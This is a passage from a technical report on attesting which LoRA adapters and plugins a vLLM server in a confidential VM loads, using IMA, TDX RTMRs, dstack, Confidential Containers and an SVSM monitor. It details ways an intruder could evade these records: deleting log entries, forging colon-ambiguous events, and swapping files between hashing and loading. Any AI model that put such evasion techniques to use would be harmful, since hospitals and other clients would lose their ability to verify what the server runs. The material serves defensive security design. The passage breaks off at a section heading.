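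Whether IMA records B also depends on how the loader opens the file. A loader might create an empty file, download B into it and read it back without closing it. IMA hashes the file when the loader opens it, before it has any contents, so B's digest never enters the log. If the loader closes and reopens the file, IMA records B.

#### Weights arrive over the network

A loader can also copy weights from a network connection into its own memory and from there to the GPU. Because the loader opens no file, no IMA hook runs and IMA records nothing under any policy. The IMA documentation describes the same gap for kernel modules, where a program can avoid the `MODULE_CHECK` rule by passing the module to the kernel from a memory buffer instead of a file. For weights, the remedy is to make the server either save every download to a file first or measure the bytes itself.

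#### Python reads a plugin

When vLLM loads a plugin written in Python, the kernel executes the Python interpreter, which opens the plugin as a data file. A policy with only the `BPRM_CHECK` and `MMAP_CHECK` rules therefore records the interpreter and its compiled libraries but not the plugin. The rule for files that vLLM reads does record the plugin.

Even then, two VMs with identical Python source can record different digests. Python saves a compiled copy of each module and reads it instead of the source if the copy seems current. By default, the compiled copy includes the source file's modification time, so its digest depends on that time. The operator can avoid this by turning off compiled copies or by shipping them in the measured image.

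Since Linux 6.14, an interpreter can request that the kernel check a script as if the kernel were about to execute it. Kernel commits from December 2024 added an IMA hook for this check. The check covers only scripts whose interpreters request it.

#### vLLM runs in a container

Containers share the VM's kernel, so IMA's hooks also work for programs inside them. The whole VM has one policy and one log. An `ima-ng` record has no field for the container, and if two containers each have a file `/adapters/b`, the path doesn't show which one opened it.

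Some rules need adjusting for containers. A container usually reads its image through an overlay filesystem, which the kernel treats as separate from the disk underneath. A rule with the disk's UUID can therefore miss files that vLLM opens through the overlay. If the container has its own range of user IDs, its root account has a different ID in the rest of the VM, so a rule with `uid=0` doesn't match that account. The operator has to write the rule with the ID that the VM's kernel uses.

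The kernel's dm-verity applies the same tree of hashes to a whole read-only disk. If the container image is on such a disk, a `CRITICAL_DATA` rule can record the disk's root hash in one entry, and the hospital can then check the image without a record for each file. An adapter that the container downloads later is not in the image, so it still needs its own record.

### IMA on Intel TDX

The steps above end by extending a TPM register, but a TDX machine has RTMRs. Imamura describes IMA in confidential VMs as extending either a vTPM's PCR or an RTMR. However, IMA in the standard Linux kernel extends only the PCR.

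In the 2024 discussion of Ortiz's patches, Dan Williams, another kernel developer, suggested RTMR support for IMA as a goal, and Xing asked how IMA's log would fit with a second log for the same registers. In 2025, Torvalds merged changes for Linux 6.16 that added an internal function kernel code can use to extend an RTMR, but IMA didn't call it.

In June 2025, Gong's *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework* stated that IMA could use only a TPM and proposed an interface for TDX and other platforms. Bottomley objected that this would create a second system alongside the kernel's existing one for confidential VMs. Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, asked that the change preserve the existing security guarantees and keep the TPM as the default. None of the kernel's IMA commits from October 2025 to August 2026 adds RTMR support, and the newest still deal only with TPMs.

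When IMA finds no TPM, it prints "No TPM chip found, activating TPM-bypass!" It still matches rules, hashes files and adds records to the log, but it does not extend any PCR. The first record in the log, `boot_aggregate`, normally contains a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which links the log to the boot measurements. Without a TPM it contains zeros, as in the log that Safford (2026) quotes in the thread *ima: debugging late_initcall_sync measurements*.

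On a TDX machine without a vTPM, IMA's log may therefore look complete, but the TDX quote doesn't cover it. An intruder who controls the program that sends the log to the hospital can delete the record for adapter C, and the hospital has no register value to check the remaining records against.

An operator who wants IMA on TDX has three options:

- **Use a vTPM.** This works with an unmodified kernel. The hospital then relies on the vTPM's signature for PCR 10, and if the vTPM runs under the host's control, the host can forge the value.
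- **Modify the kernel.** Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a kernel with an added function, `ima_rtmr_extend`, which extends an RTMR with SHA-384 digests and writes the records to the confidential VM's event log. Gong, in *IMA RoT*, also offered patches for openEuler, a Linux distribution. The operator has to maintain the modified kernel, and IMA needs an RTMR. If it takes RTMR3, the adapter loader can't keep a separate log there.
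- **Copy the records.** A program in the VM can read IMA's log and extend RTMR3 with each new record. But the extension then comes after the server has opened the file, and a malicious plugin with root access could stop the copying program before it reached the plugin's own record.

The vTPM is the practical choice for most operators if it runs inside the VM's protected memory. Otherwise, it is better for the serving software to measure the adapters and write to RTMR3 itself.

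### When the TPM starts too late

IMA can end up in bypass mode even on a machine with a working TPM. It checks for the TPM at a fixed point during boot, and some TPMs aren't ready by then, including those that connect over the SPI bus or through Arm's firmware interface FF-A. IMA then behaves as if the machine had no TPM, even though the TPM becomes available moments later.

The kernel option `IMA_INIT_LATE_SYNC`, from August 2026, starts IMA slightly later, when these TPMs are ready, so IMA can miss files that the kernel uses in the meantime. In the same thread, Yun (2026) quotes test results from two IBM platforms that show about 30 records in this interval. On Yun's own test system, the only record in the interval was the kernel version, which IMA adds as it starts.

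Yun suggested collecting the early measurements in a separate list and extending the PCR with them once the TPM was ready. Zohar objected that this would break the rule of measuring before use, because a malicious file could already have run and altered the list. The kernel developers instead gave `boot_aggregate` a different name when the option is on, so a verifier can tell from the log that IMA started late.

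The delay doesn't affect the adapters, because vLLM loads them long after boot. The unrecorded files from that interval come from the initial RAM disk. If the boot measurements cover that disk, as they do on a directly booted SEV-SNP guest, the hospital has already checked those files. If not, the hospital should refuse a late start, because one of the files could have tampered with the kernel, which makes all later measurements.

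## Measurement by the serving software

IMA can record that vLLM opened a file, but not that the file is adapter B, which base model B modifies or how strongly. It records nothing when the weights arrive over the network. The loader has all this information, so it can do the measuring instead:

1. The loader fetches B into memory that no other program can change.
2. It hashes the weights and the configuration.
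3. It builds a load event that contains these digests.
4. It extends a runtime register with the event's digest and adds the event to the log.
5. It puts B into use.

If step 4 fails, the loader has to stop. Otherwise an intruder could crash the program that keeps the log and then load adapter C without a record.

The loader can do step 4 in its own process or leave it to an agent, a separate program in the VM that controls the register and the log. A message that the Intel engineer Sathyanarayanan quoted on a kernel mailing list describes a similar arrangement for containers, in which a trusted agent measures each container image and extends an RTMR.

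### What a load event contains

This illustrative event records the loading of B, with shortened digests:

```
{"v":1,"type":"adapter.load","name":"B",
 "weights":"sha384:c41d…","config":"sha384:09be…",
 "scale":"2","base":"sha384:7f3a…"}
```

The loader hashes the exact bytes of this text, e, to get d = H(e), and extends the register with d. The log must keep e unchanged, because a program that parses and rewrites the JSON may reorder the fields or change the spacing, and the digest would then no longer match.

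The hash has to cover every field in the log, because an intruder who controls the program that delivers the log can edit any field the hash leaves out, and replay will still succeed.

| Field | What it establishes | What an intruder could hide if the hash left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the event is a load, an unload or something else | A load of C, relabelled as an unload |
| Name | The name that customers use in requests | That requests for "B" go to adapter A |
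| Weights digest | The matrices U and V | Any change to the adapter's weights |
| Configuration digest | The rank, the scaling constant and other settings | A different configuration file |
| Scale | The factor that the server applies | A factor that code set in memory |
| Base digest | The frozen weights W₀ | The same adapter on another base model |

Suppose a loader extends RTMR3 with the weights digest alone and records the other fields only in the log. B makes the model warn about dangerous drug combinations, but the server loads B with a scale of zero, so the warnings never appear. The intruder changes the scale in the log from 0 to 2. Both versions of the event extend the register with the same 48 bytes, so replay succeeds and the hospital believes that B is working.

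The event needs a digest of the whole configuration file because r and α alone don't determine the scale. LoRA normally multiplies the update by α/r, but a flag in the file can turn on a variant called rsLoRA, which multiplies it by α/√r. With r = 16 and α = 32, the factor is 2 for standard LoRA and 8 for rsLoRA. The loader should also record the factor itself, since code can override the file.

The base digest matters because a server will usually accept B on any base model whose matrices have the right shapes. The developer may have tested B on one release of the base model while the server runs another. A large base model consists of many files, so the loader can write a sorted list of their names and digests, hash the list and use the result as the base digest. An earlier event should contain the list so the hospital can compare it with the files it accepts.

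### Unloading, activating and merging

A load event has to come before the artifact's first use, and an unload event has to come after the loader has removed the artifact from memory. If the server crashes after the removal but before the unload event, the log lists an artifact that is no longer loaded, which is safer than omitting one that still is.

A false unload event is more dangerous than a false load event, because it can lead a hospital that forbids adapter C to send notes to a server that still holds C. A cautious hospital can ignore unload events and accept the VM only if every adapter it has ever loaded is acceptable.

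An activate event makes sense for a server that uses one adapter at a time for all requests. vLLM picks an adapter for each request and can process requests for A, B and C in the same batch. Recording an event for every choice would add a log entry per request, and the hospital still couldn't tell which entry belonged to its own request. If the hospital needs to know which adapter produced an answer, the server can sign the answer together with the adapter's digest.

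Some operators merge an adapter into the base weights to save computation. The server calculates W₀ + (α/r)·UV once, stores the result in place of W₀ and discards the adapter. The weights in memory then don't match any file. Hashing them takes as long as hashing a full fine-tune, and the hospital may have no reference value, because different processors can round the sums differently.

A merge event is more practical. It contains the scale, the number format, and the digests of the base model and the adapter. The hospital trusts the accepted code to do the arithmetic. Later adapter events should use the merge event's digest as their base digest, because the original base model is no longer in memory.

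Subtracting a merged adapter doesn't reliably restore the base weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the sum rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.9961. An event that records the unmerging therefore can't reuse the original base digest unless the server has reloaded the base model.

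If B's owner does the merging beforehand, the VM receives an ordinary full fine-tune. The loader records it as a new base model, and the hospital needs a reference value for the merged file.

### A plugin that fetches more code

The loader can hash a plugin and record the digest before importing it. If the plugin then downloads a Python script into memory and executes it, the log will contain only the plugin's digest, because the loader is not involved in that download and IMA has no file to measure.

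That digest is enough if the hospital, or somebody it trusts, has reviewed the plugin and found that it records whatever it fetches before running it. Each piece of code then measures the next, as in a measured boot. The review has to include the plugin's libraries, so the load event should also list their digests.

Few hospitals will review every plugin, so restricting what plugins can do is usually better. The operator can block network access from the server process and let only the loader download files. A plugin can then download more code only through the loader, which records it. These restrictions have to be part of the measured image, or the hospital can't rely on them.

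Adapters can also contain code. PyTorch's older file format uses Python's pickle, which can run code while reading a file. The loader should accept only formats that hold plain numbers, such as safetensors, or use a reading mode that blocks such code.

### dstack

dstack is an open-source framework that runs ordinary Docker containers in TDX virtual machines, and its introductory example runs vLLM. A program called the guest agent, inside the VM, supplies applications with keys and quotes through a local socket.

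Before any application starts, dstack extends RTMR3 with ten events. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026), a guide from the company behind dstack, lists them in order:

| Events | What they record |
|---|---|
| `system-preparing` | Start of setup |
| `app-id`, `compose-hash`, `instance-id` | The application, its configuration and this particular VM |
| `boot-mr-done` | End of the application's identity |
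| `mr-kms`, `os-image-hash`, `key-provider` | The key service, the operating system image and the source of the keys |
| `storage-fs` | The type of filesystem |
| `system-ready` | End of setup |

The `boot-mr-done` event comes halfway through the sequence, despite its name. zkSecurity (2025), a firm that audited dstack, explains that the VM records the first five events before it requests or generates its keys. The key service can therefore check which application is making the request before it releases the application's disk key. Adapter events come after `system-ready`, when the containers are running.

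The `compose-hash` event contains the SHA-256 digest of the application's configuration, including the text of its Docker Compose file. dstack's example specifies the container image as `vllm/vllm-openai:latest` and the model as `Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct`. The publishers can change the contents under either name without changing `compose-hash`. An operator can pin the container image by writing its digest into the file, but still needs a load event to record the weights.

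#### Who keeps the log

An application running on dstack can add its own events to RTMR3. According to the documentation of dstack's Python library, the application calls `emit_event`, and the guest agent extends RTMR3 with the event. This requires version 0.5.0 or later of dstack's operating system. Phala's documentation for the JavaScript library says the event is also added to the log that accompanies the next quote, so the application doesn't need its own log. Two other guides describe RTMR3 more narrowly. dstack's attestation guide calls it a record of details from startup, and Phala's guide counts only the ten boot events.

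In the running example, the loader would call:

`client.emit_event('adapter_loaded', record)`

where `record` is the text of the load event for B. The Python documentation has a similar example, `emit_event('plugin_initialized', 'auth-v2')`. That example is a poor model for adapters because `auth-v2` is only a name, and the plugin's contents could change without changing the event.

The agent records whatever the caller sends and doesn't hash the adapter, so any container with access to the agent's socket can emit a false event for B. The operator can keep vLLM's plugins away from the socket by giving only a separate loader container access to it. If the loader writes to the kernel's RTMR3 file directly, the agent's log will lack that entry and replay will fail. According to Phala's migration notes, the call doesn't work in dstack's simulator, so an operator needs real TDX hardware to test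 it.

#### Two events with one digest

Phala's guide gives the digest of an event as

SHA384(0x08000001 || ":" || name || ":" || payload)

where 0x08000001 is the event type that every dstack event shares. The name and the payload are both inside the hash, but their lengths aren't. These two events therefore have the same digest:

- name `adapter_loaded`, payload `C:9d2e…`
- name `adapter_loaded:C`, payload `9d2e…`

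In both cases, the text after the event type is `:adapter_loaded:C:9d2e…`. Suppose the loader emits the first event, and the hospital's verifier collects every event named `adapter_loaded` and ignores events with names it doesn't recognise. An intruder who controls delivery of the log can replace the first event with the second. Replay still succeeds, but the verifier never examines C.

The verifier can prevent this by rejecting event names that contain a colon. The name then always ends at the second colon, so the bytes can be read in only one way. The verifier should also reject unknown events instead of skipping them, and read `compose-hash` only from its place before `boot-mr-done`, so that a later event with the same name can't override it.

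dstack's formats are still changing. According to dstack's *Releases*, version 0.5.9, from April 2026, changed how dstack packages its attestations and prepared for a second version in canonical JSON, which allows only one way of writing the same data. It also restricted access to the event log. Phala's guide appeared in June and still uses the formula with colons. A verifier should check the version before it chooses a rule and refuse versions it doesn't recognise.

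#### The shortcut that misses adapters

Even without adapters, nobody can predict RTMR3 on a dstack VM that uses a key service. The VM tries several instances of the service at startup and records the measurement of the one that responds, so the `mr-kms` event can differ between boots. Phala therefore recommends a simpler way to check the application's identity, by comparing the quote's MRCONFIGID field with a value calculated in advance.

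This works well for the configuration, but a field fixed before boot contains no information about adapters, so the hospital also has to replay RTMR3.

### Confidential Containers and Confidential Space

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods, which are groups of containers, inside confidential VMs. Its attestation agent also lets applications record events. According to *Runtime Attestation*, a page of the project's documentation, an application sends the agent a request with three fields. For B, they could be:

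```
{"domain":"hospital-ai.example/loader",
 "operation":"adapter.load",
 "content":"…"}
```

The operator first has to enable the agent's web interface and event log. The documented configuration selects register 17, which usually means RTMR3 on TDX. RTMR3 appears in the log as index 4 because the log's numbering starts with MRTD at 0. The agent sends the log to Trustee, the project's verifier, which compares it with the hardware evidence.

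The sample log joins the three fields with spaces, so it has the same weakness as dstack's colons if a domain or an operation can contain a space. A verifier should accept only domains and operations without spaces. The domain also doesn't prove who sent the event, because the caller fills it in. The agent listens at a local network address that all containers in a pod share, so a vLLM plugin could send a request under the loader's domain.

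Since not every platform supports these measurements, the loader should confirm that the register has changed before it uses B.

The project can also measure container images without help from the application. Wang (2024) contributed code that extends a register with an image's full name and digest when the VM downloads the image. The code that fetches the image also measures it, so the application can't give a false digest. The feature was off by default. A reviewer asked for a common specification of domains and operations, because the first version labelled its events with the name of an internal software library.

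An image's digest still doesn't show what happens to the container later. A speaker at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, pointed out that a pod's integrity is hard to guarantee because commands can create, update or delete its containers at any time. Adapters have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Google's Confidential Space is more restrictive and runs one container in a hardened VM. Before starting the container, a program called the launcher records the image's name and digest, the restart policy, the command-line arguments and the environment variables. It measures these events into PCR 13 of the vTPM, or RTMR3 on TDX. The launcher then adds a separator, and Google's verification code rejects any launcher event that comes after it.

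These events describe how the container started. If the operator starts vLLM with the argument `--lora-modules B=/adapters/b`, the log contains that text but no digest of B. Google documents no call that the container can use to record a later load.

The launcher's events avoid the problem with colons and spaces because each field starts with numbers for its type and length, and the hash covers both. `adapter_loaded` would have length 14 and `adapter_loaded:C` length 16, so the two events above would have different digests. The *Canonical Event Log Format* (2025) from TCG, the industry group that specifies TPMs, defines this encoding and two others, CBOR and JSON.

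In the discussion of his kernel patches, Xing argued that applications should store and extend events in the same way, so that any verifier can replay them, but that each application should define what its events contain. The hospital could then use a general program for replay and its own small set of rules for adapters.

### Where the measurement goes in vLLM

No AI service has publicly documented that it records its adapter loads in this way. dstack lists OpenRouter and NEAR AI among its users and shows how to run vLLM, but its instructions don't cover adapters loaded at run time. An operator would have to add the measuring step to vLLM's loading process, which works as follows:

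1. An operator sends a request to `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, or a customer asks for an unknown adapter and a resolver plugin finds it.
2. The front-end process passes the adapter's name, number and path to the worker processes, normally one for each GPU.
3. Each worker reads the adapter's configuration file and then its weight file into ordinary memory.
4. Each worker copies the matrices into a slot on its GPU when a request needs them.

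An operator can write a resolver plugin for step 1 that takes the measurement, without modifying vLLM. The plugin would download B, hash it, emit the event and return the path. The operator would also have to block `/v1/load_lora_adapter` separately, because requests to it bypass the plugin and the setting that enables the plugin route, `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, also enables that endpoint.

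Measuring in step 1 also misses reloads. vLLM keeps a limited number of adapters in memory and drops the least recently used one when it needs space. If a customer asks for that adapter again, the worker rereads its files from the stored path without another load request. Suppose vLLM loads B at 10:00 and drops it at 10:20, and somebody replaces its files at 10:25. When a customer asks for B at 10:30, the worker loads the new version, but the log still contains only the event from 10:00.

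The measurement therefore belongs between steps 3 and 4, in the workers. Each worker hashes the bytes it has read, emits the event and waits for the agent's confirmation before it copies anything to the GPU. The same code runs for first loads and reloads, whichever route the request took.

A server with four GPUs would produce four events for B. Each event can include the worker's number, so the hospital can tell them apart. If three workers report one digest and the fourth reports another, the file changed between their reads, and the hospital should refuse the service.

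This placement requires a modified vLLM, which the operator has to maintain through every update. The workers also need access to the agent's socket, and plugins in the same processes get that access too. A separate loader that downloads B, records it and gives vLLM a read-only copy avoids both problems, provided vLLM can't read adapters from anywhere else.

### What the verifier has to trust

A load event is more useful to the hospital than an IMA record, because it can identify the base model, the scale and the name that customers use. It can also cover reloads and adapters that the loader decrypts in memory.

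If vLLM's workers do the measuring, the hospital has to trust vLLM, PyTorch, the Python interpreter and every plugin in the same process, as well as the kernel. An intruder who exploits a bug in any of them can load C without recording the event. With a separate loader, the hospital only has to trust the kernel, one small program and the rules that keep vLLM from loading weights from other sources.

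Using both lets the hospital detect a skipped event. IMA records every file that vLLM opens, and the loader records every adapter. If IMA's log contains a weight file whose digest isn't in any load event, vLLM opened that file without recording it as an adapter. The comparison works only if both logs use the same hash function for files, and it still misses weights that an intruder brings in over the network.

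## Whether the bytes measured are the bytes used

Replay proves that a digest for adapter B went into the register. What matters to the hospital is which bytes the inference library received. Let h be the digest in B's load event and b the bytes that the library turned into B's matrices. The hospital relies on the premise that

H(b) = h

The quote and the log depend only on h. If somebody changes the file after the loader computes h, the quote and the log stay the same, so checking them cannot establish that the bytes measured are the bytes used. That has to follow from how the loader works.

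It helps to separate three claims:

- **Hashing:** the loader computed h from a file containing B.
- **Loading:** the library received the same bytes.
- **Activation:** B's matrices affected what the model computed.

A correct digest in the log supports only the claim about hashing.

The premise covers only the library's input. The library may convert the numbers to another format or divide them among several GPUs, so the weights in GPU memory often don't hash to h, and the hospital has to trust the accepted code to handle these changes correctly. The weights also need protection when they are copied to the GPU, because they leave the VM's protected memory. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran their models on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential-computing mode and had the verifier check evidence from both the GPU and the processor.

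### Replacing a file after the check

Security engineers call the gap between hashing and loading "time of check to time of use". Suppose the loader hashes B's weight file at 10:00:00 and extends RTMR3, and vLLM opens the file by its path at 10:00:02. In those two seconds, a plugin with write access can put a different file at that path. The host can also replace the file's contents if the file is on an unauthenticated disk and the kernel has to read it from that disk again.

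The log can also record a newer version of an adapter than the one the server is using. In vLLM's source code, a worker loads an adapter only if the adapter's ID number isn't already in its list, and the sample cloud-storage plugin in vLLM's guide computes that number from the adapter's name. If a plugin downloads and records version 2 of B while a worker still holds version 1 under the same number, the worker keeps using version 1. The operator can avoid this by giving every new digest a new ID.

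Li and colleagues tested the gap on real TDX hardware. Their service runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small open base model, with one private adapter that extracts hotel and restaurant preferences from dialogues. They compared two loaders that make the same digest checks and differ only in what happens next:

- One loader reads each file once, checks its digest and builds the library's tensors from the bytes already in memory.
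- The other checks the digest and then lets the library open the file again by its path.

The researchers put the files in a writable directory and replaced the base model's weights after the check. This changed all 180 outputs from the loader that reopened the path and none of the 180 from the loader that used the bytes in memory. Without a replacement, the two loaders produced identical outputs in all 180 pairs. When the researchers replaced the weights before the check, the loaders rejected them in all 24 processes.

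The researchers chose when to replace the base weights, so these results show what happens if an attacker replaces them between measurement and use, but not how often an attacker would succeed in doing so. The test did not cover the private adapter. The service decrypts that adapter and builds its matrices in memory, without writing the decrypted weights to an ordinary file. vLLM reads adapters from ordinary files, so they face the same risk as the base weights in the experiment.

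The second loader was safe on a read-only image because reopening a path does no harm if nobody can change the file it leads to. The two loaders' outputs matched in all 144 pairs, and all 24 attempts by the service's account to write to the files failed.

#### What the protection cost

Over 12 boots of the VM, a request to the protected service took 1.0094 times as long as the same inference called directly inside the VM (95% interval 1.0064 to 1.0126). For the shortest requests, the ratio was 1.022. Both the service and the direct calls ran under TDX, so the extra 0.94% is time added by the service around the model, for work such as encryption and passing messages. It excludes TDX's own overhead and any time added by safer loading.

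The service took a median of 6.17 seconds to load from checked bytes and 5.62 seconds to load by path. The estimated ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.30, so the experiment doesn't establish whether checked loading is slower. The base model's files were also small, at about 390 megabytes.

#### What carries over to three adapters

Li and colleagues built a service that fixes one adapter in an approved program and doesn't extend a register when it loads something. They leave services with several adapters to future work.

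The result about the two loaders still applies to A, B and C, because it concerns only the step between hashing and loading, which every loader has. The study doesn't test whether a log stays accurate as adapters are loaded and unloaded, and its timings don't include register extensions or log entries.

### Closing the gap

| Remedy | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Hash and load from one buffer | The library accepts bytes or tensors instead of a path, and no other process can write to the buffer |
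| Read-only storage | Neither the host nor a program in the VM can change the files or put others in their place |
| fs-verity | The load event contains the fs-verity digest, and the library opens the file with that digest |
| Measure before use | The register extension succeeds before any request can use the adapter |

The other three all require measuring the bytes before use, because they keep the bytes the same but don't ensure that anyone records them in time.

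A single buffer is the best choice for adapters. The encrypted adapter in Li and colleagues' study was about 51 megabytes, which any AI server can hold in memory. A 140-gigabyte fine-tune may not fit in ordinary memory, but the loader can read it into private memory one piece at a time, add each piece to the running hash and copy that same piece to the GPU. It then blocks all requests to the model until the final digest is in the register.

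Memory-mapping a file doesn't keep a fixed copy of it in memory, although the program sees the file's contents as ordinary memory. The kernel reads mapped pages from disk when the program first touches them. If memory runs short, it can drop an unchanged page and read it from disk again later, and a hostile host can then supply different bytes. Duddu and He hash the copy in protected memory. If the data are too large to stay there, their design checks them against the recorded digest when the program accesses them.

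Opening the file once and using the same file handle for hashing and loading protects against an attacker who puts another file at the path, but not against one who rewrites the original file in place.

A read-only mount restricts only programs inside the VM, so the host can still change the underlying disk. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their image in the initial RAM disk, which is in the VM's protected memory after boot. An image on an ordinary disk needs a hash tree, such as dm-verity's, to detect changed blocks.

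Where the operator can't change the loader, IMA's violation records reveal some replacements of the measured bytes. Roberto Sassu (2025), a kernel developer, noted in the mailing-list thread *Add O_DENY_WRITE* that the kernel still needed to run the violation test in the hook that checks scripts on behalf of interpreters.

Even the kernel's own file loading had this gap. In 2018, kernel developers noticed that the security check on files such as kernel modules and firmware ran before the kernel blocked other programs from writing to them. Zohar (2018) pointed out in *exec: Set file unwritable before LSM check* that IMA might then measure one version of an unsigned file while the kernel used another, without recording a violation. The proposed patch blocked writes before running the check.

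A system can also hash an artifact again after loading it. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) does this for software in the protected part of Arm chips. After a set interval, the system rehashes the parts of a component that should never change and compares the result with the original digest. A loader could do the same with B's matrices. This would catch a lasting change, but an attacker could alter the weights and restore them between checks undetected. Mao and Chang exclude check-to-use attacks from their threat model.

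### Whether the adapter affects the output

Li and colleagues ran 48 requests three times each in three modes. In the enabled mode the adapter had its normal scale of 2, in the disabled mode the server had no adapter, and in the zero-scale mode the server loaded the real adapter but multiplied its contribution by zero.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Enabled and disabled | Different in 144 of 144 pairs |
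| Enabled and zero-scale | Different in 144 of 144 pairs |
| Disabled and zero-scale | Identical in 144 of 144 pairs |

A server that loaded the right adapter bytes but applied them at zero scale behaved exactly like a server without an adapter. Losing the adapter's effect can greatly reduce accuracy. On a GPU, the model with its adapter gave a completely correct answer for 62% of 400 dialogues. The base model, with three worked examples in the prompt instead of the adapter, did so for 14.25%.

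The researchers' service also checks an adapter's structure before using it, including the names, shapes and types of all 392 matrices, the rank and the scale. It rejected all 36 altered versions they tried. This check can't replace the output comparison, because an adapter can have the right structure and still have no effect on the model's output.

Ordinary configuration errors can have the same effect as an attack. vLLM's guide describes several settings that change what a correctly loaded adapter does:

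- `--lora-target-modules` limits adapters to certain parts of the model. With the value `o_proj`, the server applies only the matrices for one kind of layer and ignores the rest of B.
- For some mixture-of-experts models, the operator has to declare how the adapter file arranges its matrices. vLLM doesn't check the declaration. If it is wrong, the weights go into the wrong places and the model produces garbage, with no error when the adapter loads.
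- An operator can assign default adapters to images and audio. If a request contains both and each has its own adapter, vLLM applies neither.

A mistake in the loading code can also leave the adapter out. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, which covers a widely used adapter library, warns that developers often load a trained adapter with `get_peft_model()`, which is meant for creating a new one. A new adapter commonly starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so UV = 0 and the model behaves like the base model. If the loader hashed B's file before this mistake, the log would contain B's correct digest.

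The load event should include the settings that control where and how the server applies the adapter. The loader can also run a short test after loading the adapter. It computes the model's raw scores for a fixed prompt with the adapter enabled and disabled, checks that they differ, and records the result in a separate event. This would catch an adapter that is empty or has a scale of zero, but it wouldn't prove that the adapter contributed to a particular answer.

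For each answer, Duddu and He's system signs a hash that covers the system prompt, the input, the model's digest and the output, together with the verifier's nonce. A hospital could use the signed statement to link an answer to B. But the program that runs the model also prepares the statement, so the hospital still has to trust that program to apply B properly. The model's digest is a hash of the weights, taken once at startup. A service that swaps adapters would have to update the digest at every load and include the scale in it.

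### Artifacts that nobody measures

So far, the loader has at least tried to measure each artifact. It is harder to establish that nothing else has loaded.

If a plugin loads C without recording it, neither the log nor the register changes. The hospital receives the same evidence as if C had never loaded, so replay cannot reveal the difference. Lacko and Švenda acknowledge the same limit for their tool, which observes TPM traffic from outside the VM, because an unmeasured component produces no such traffic.

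A missing measurement undermines some conclusions more than others. To conclude that B has loaded, the hospital needs to trust only the code that measures B. To conclude that C has not loaded, it needs to know that every possible route into the server passes through a measurement. Besides the loading request and the resolver plugins, vLLM has several such routes:

- The operator can name adapters on the command line, and the server loads them as it starts.
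- Some models that handle speech or images, such as Granite Speech, come with their own adapters. The operator can set these to apply automatically, without any customer asking for them.
- A request can replace an adapter in place under its old name.
- Code inside the server process can write new numbers directly into the model's matrices. No file or loading request is involved.

An operator can put the measurement in code that the first three routes share. Preventing direct writes to memory requires restrictions on what can run in the VM. In Li and colleagues' fixed image, the service runs under an unprivileged account and its processes can't gain new privileges. The image also restricts debugging other processes, loading kernel modules and replacing the kernel, and has no interactive console. These restrictions are part of the measured image, so the client can verify that they were there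 at boot.

They don't help if an intruder takes over the guest kernel, because the kernel can write to any process's memory. The intruder can also disable IMA or change the loader. The remaining option is to move the measuring code somewhere the kernel can't tamper with it.

### Enforcement from a more privileged layer

AMD SEV-SNP divides a confidential VM into four privilege levels (VMPLs). VMPL0 is the most privileged, and the guest kernel can run at a lower level. The Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) usually runs at VMPL0, and Asad and colleagues describe it as a small program that the launch measurement covers. The guest kernel can't read or change the SVSM's memory, even if an attacker controls the kernel.

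Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, put a monitor in the SVSM that checks programs and shared libraries before they run. The guest kernel, at VMPL1, intercepts three kinds of request:

- `execve`, which starts a program;
- `mmap` with execute permission, which loads a shared library;
- `mprotect`, when it makes existing memory executable.

For each request, the kernel calls the monitor and passes it the code's location in memory. The monitor hashes the code and checks a signed policy for the combination of request, file type and digest. It adds a record to a log in its own memory, extends PCR 16 of a vTPM that also runs in VMPL0, and returns its decision, which the kernel enforces. By default, the system refuses if a program tries to make memory that doesn't come from a file executable.

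The policy can change while the VM is running. Each new version is signed and numbered, and the monitor rejects older versions, so an intruder can't restore a policy that allowed a vulnerable library.

Mao and Chang measured how much longer each kind of request took on an AMD server:

| Request | Slowdown with enforcement | With the fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Start a 4-kilobyte program | 1.11× | 1.08× |
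| Start a 1-megabyte program | 9.19× | 8.49× |
| Load one shared library | 1.71–3.29× | 1.22–1.98× |
| Load 16 shared libraries | 2.54–2.60× | 1.30–1.33× |

The fast path is a compact table in the guest kernel that can rule out files missing from the policy. The kernel refuses such files without calling the monitor. An approved file still needs the full check, so the much lower figures for shared libraries don't mean that approved libraries load that quickly. Hashing accounts for most of the overhead for large programs. An inference server loads most of its code at startup, so most of that overhead would occur then.

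#### What the monitor can't guarantee

PS-UIE protects its decisions and records from the guest kernel, but it relies on the kernel to report every request to the monitor. An intruder who controls the kernel can make code executable without calling the monitor, and the log and the quote will still agree.

On SEV-SNP, software at VMPL0 can remove execute permission from memory pages at less privileged levels, and a kernel running at one of those levels can't restore it. According to Mao and Chang, an earlier system called VMPL-KMI uses these permissions to protect kernel modules. A monitor could in principle keep every page non-executable until it had approved the contents, although managing permissions for all programs would add work.

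Ordinary software can reset PCR 16 on a standard TPM, so a verifier should accept this evidence only from a vTPM that blocks such resets.

The gap between check and use can also reappear after the monitor hashes pages in memory, because the kernel may later drop a page and reload it from disk. The disk therefore needs its own integrity protection.

For the running example, the biggest limitation is that PS-UIE covers only machine code in files. Adapter C contains numbers, which the server reads without making them executable, so the monitor does not cover them. It misses Python plugins for the same reason. The rule against executable memory not backed by a file would block software that compiles code as it runs, including some AI software.

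Extending the design to adapters would require the kernel or the loader to report each adapter to the monitor before use. The monitor would also have to hash far more data, since a 51-megabyte adapter is about 50 times the size of the largest program in Mao and Chang's tests. The extended design would protect the record of B from a later kernel compromise. An unreported load of C would still leave no trace, because the monitor can't recognise an adapter among the other numbers in the server's memory.

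## Keeping the log and the register in the same order

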